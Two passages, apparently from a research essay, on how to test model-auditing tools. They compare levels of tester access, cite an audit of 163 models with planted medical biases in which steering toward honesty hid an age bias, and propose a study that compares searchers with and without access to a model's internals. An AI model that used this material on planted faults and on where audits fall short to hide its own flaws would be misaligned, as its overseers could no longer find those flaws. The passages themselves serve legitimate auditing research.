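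Testers can have different levels of access to a model, and each level needs its own comparison. They may have a chat window, control over the raw prompt, the weights, the training data or an unaltered copy of the model. An unaltered copy helped the most successful entrants in the image trojan competition. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that researchers should measure what internal tools add to prompting, because people with the weights can also write prompts. In their audit of 163 models with planted medical biases, all three internal tools helped to uncover a bias about race, but steering towards honesty made a bias about age harder to find.

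Novelty is the hardest condition to control, because a planted fault has only one right answer and may leave artificial traces. Researchers could instead give the same model, with no planted fault, to searchers with and without access to its internals, and collect the failing inputs each side finds. Before the search, people who know only the model's task would list the failures they expect, and neither side would get credit for those. Other testers would then check the remaining failures on new inputs and count those that only one side found.
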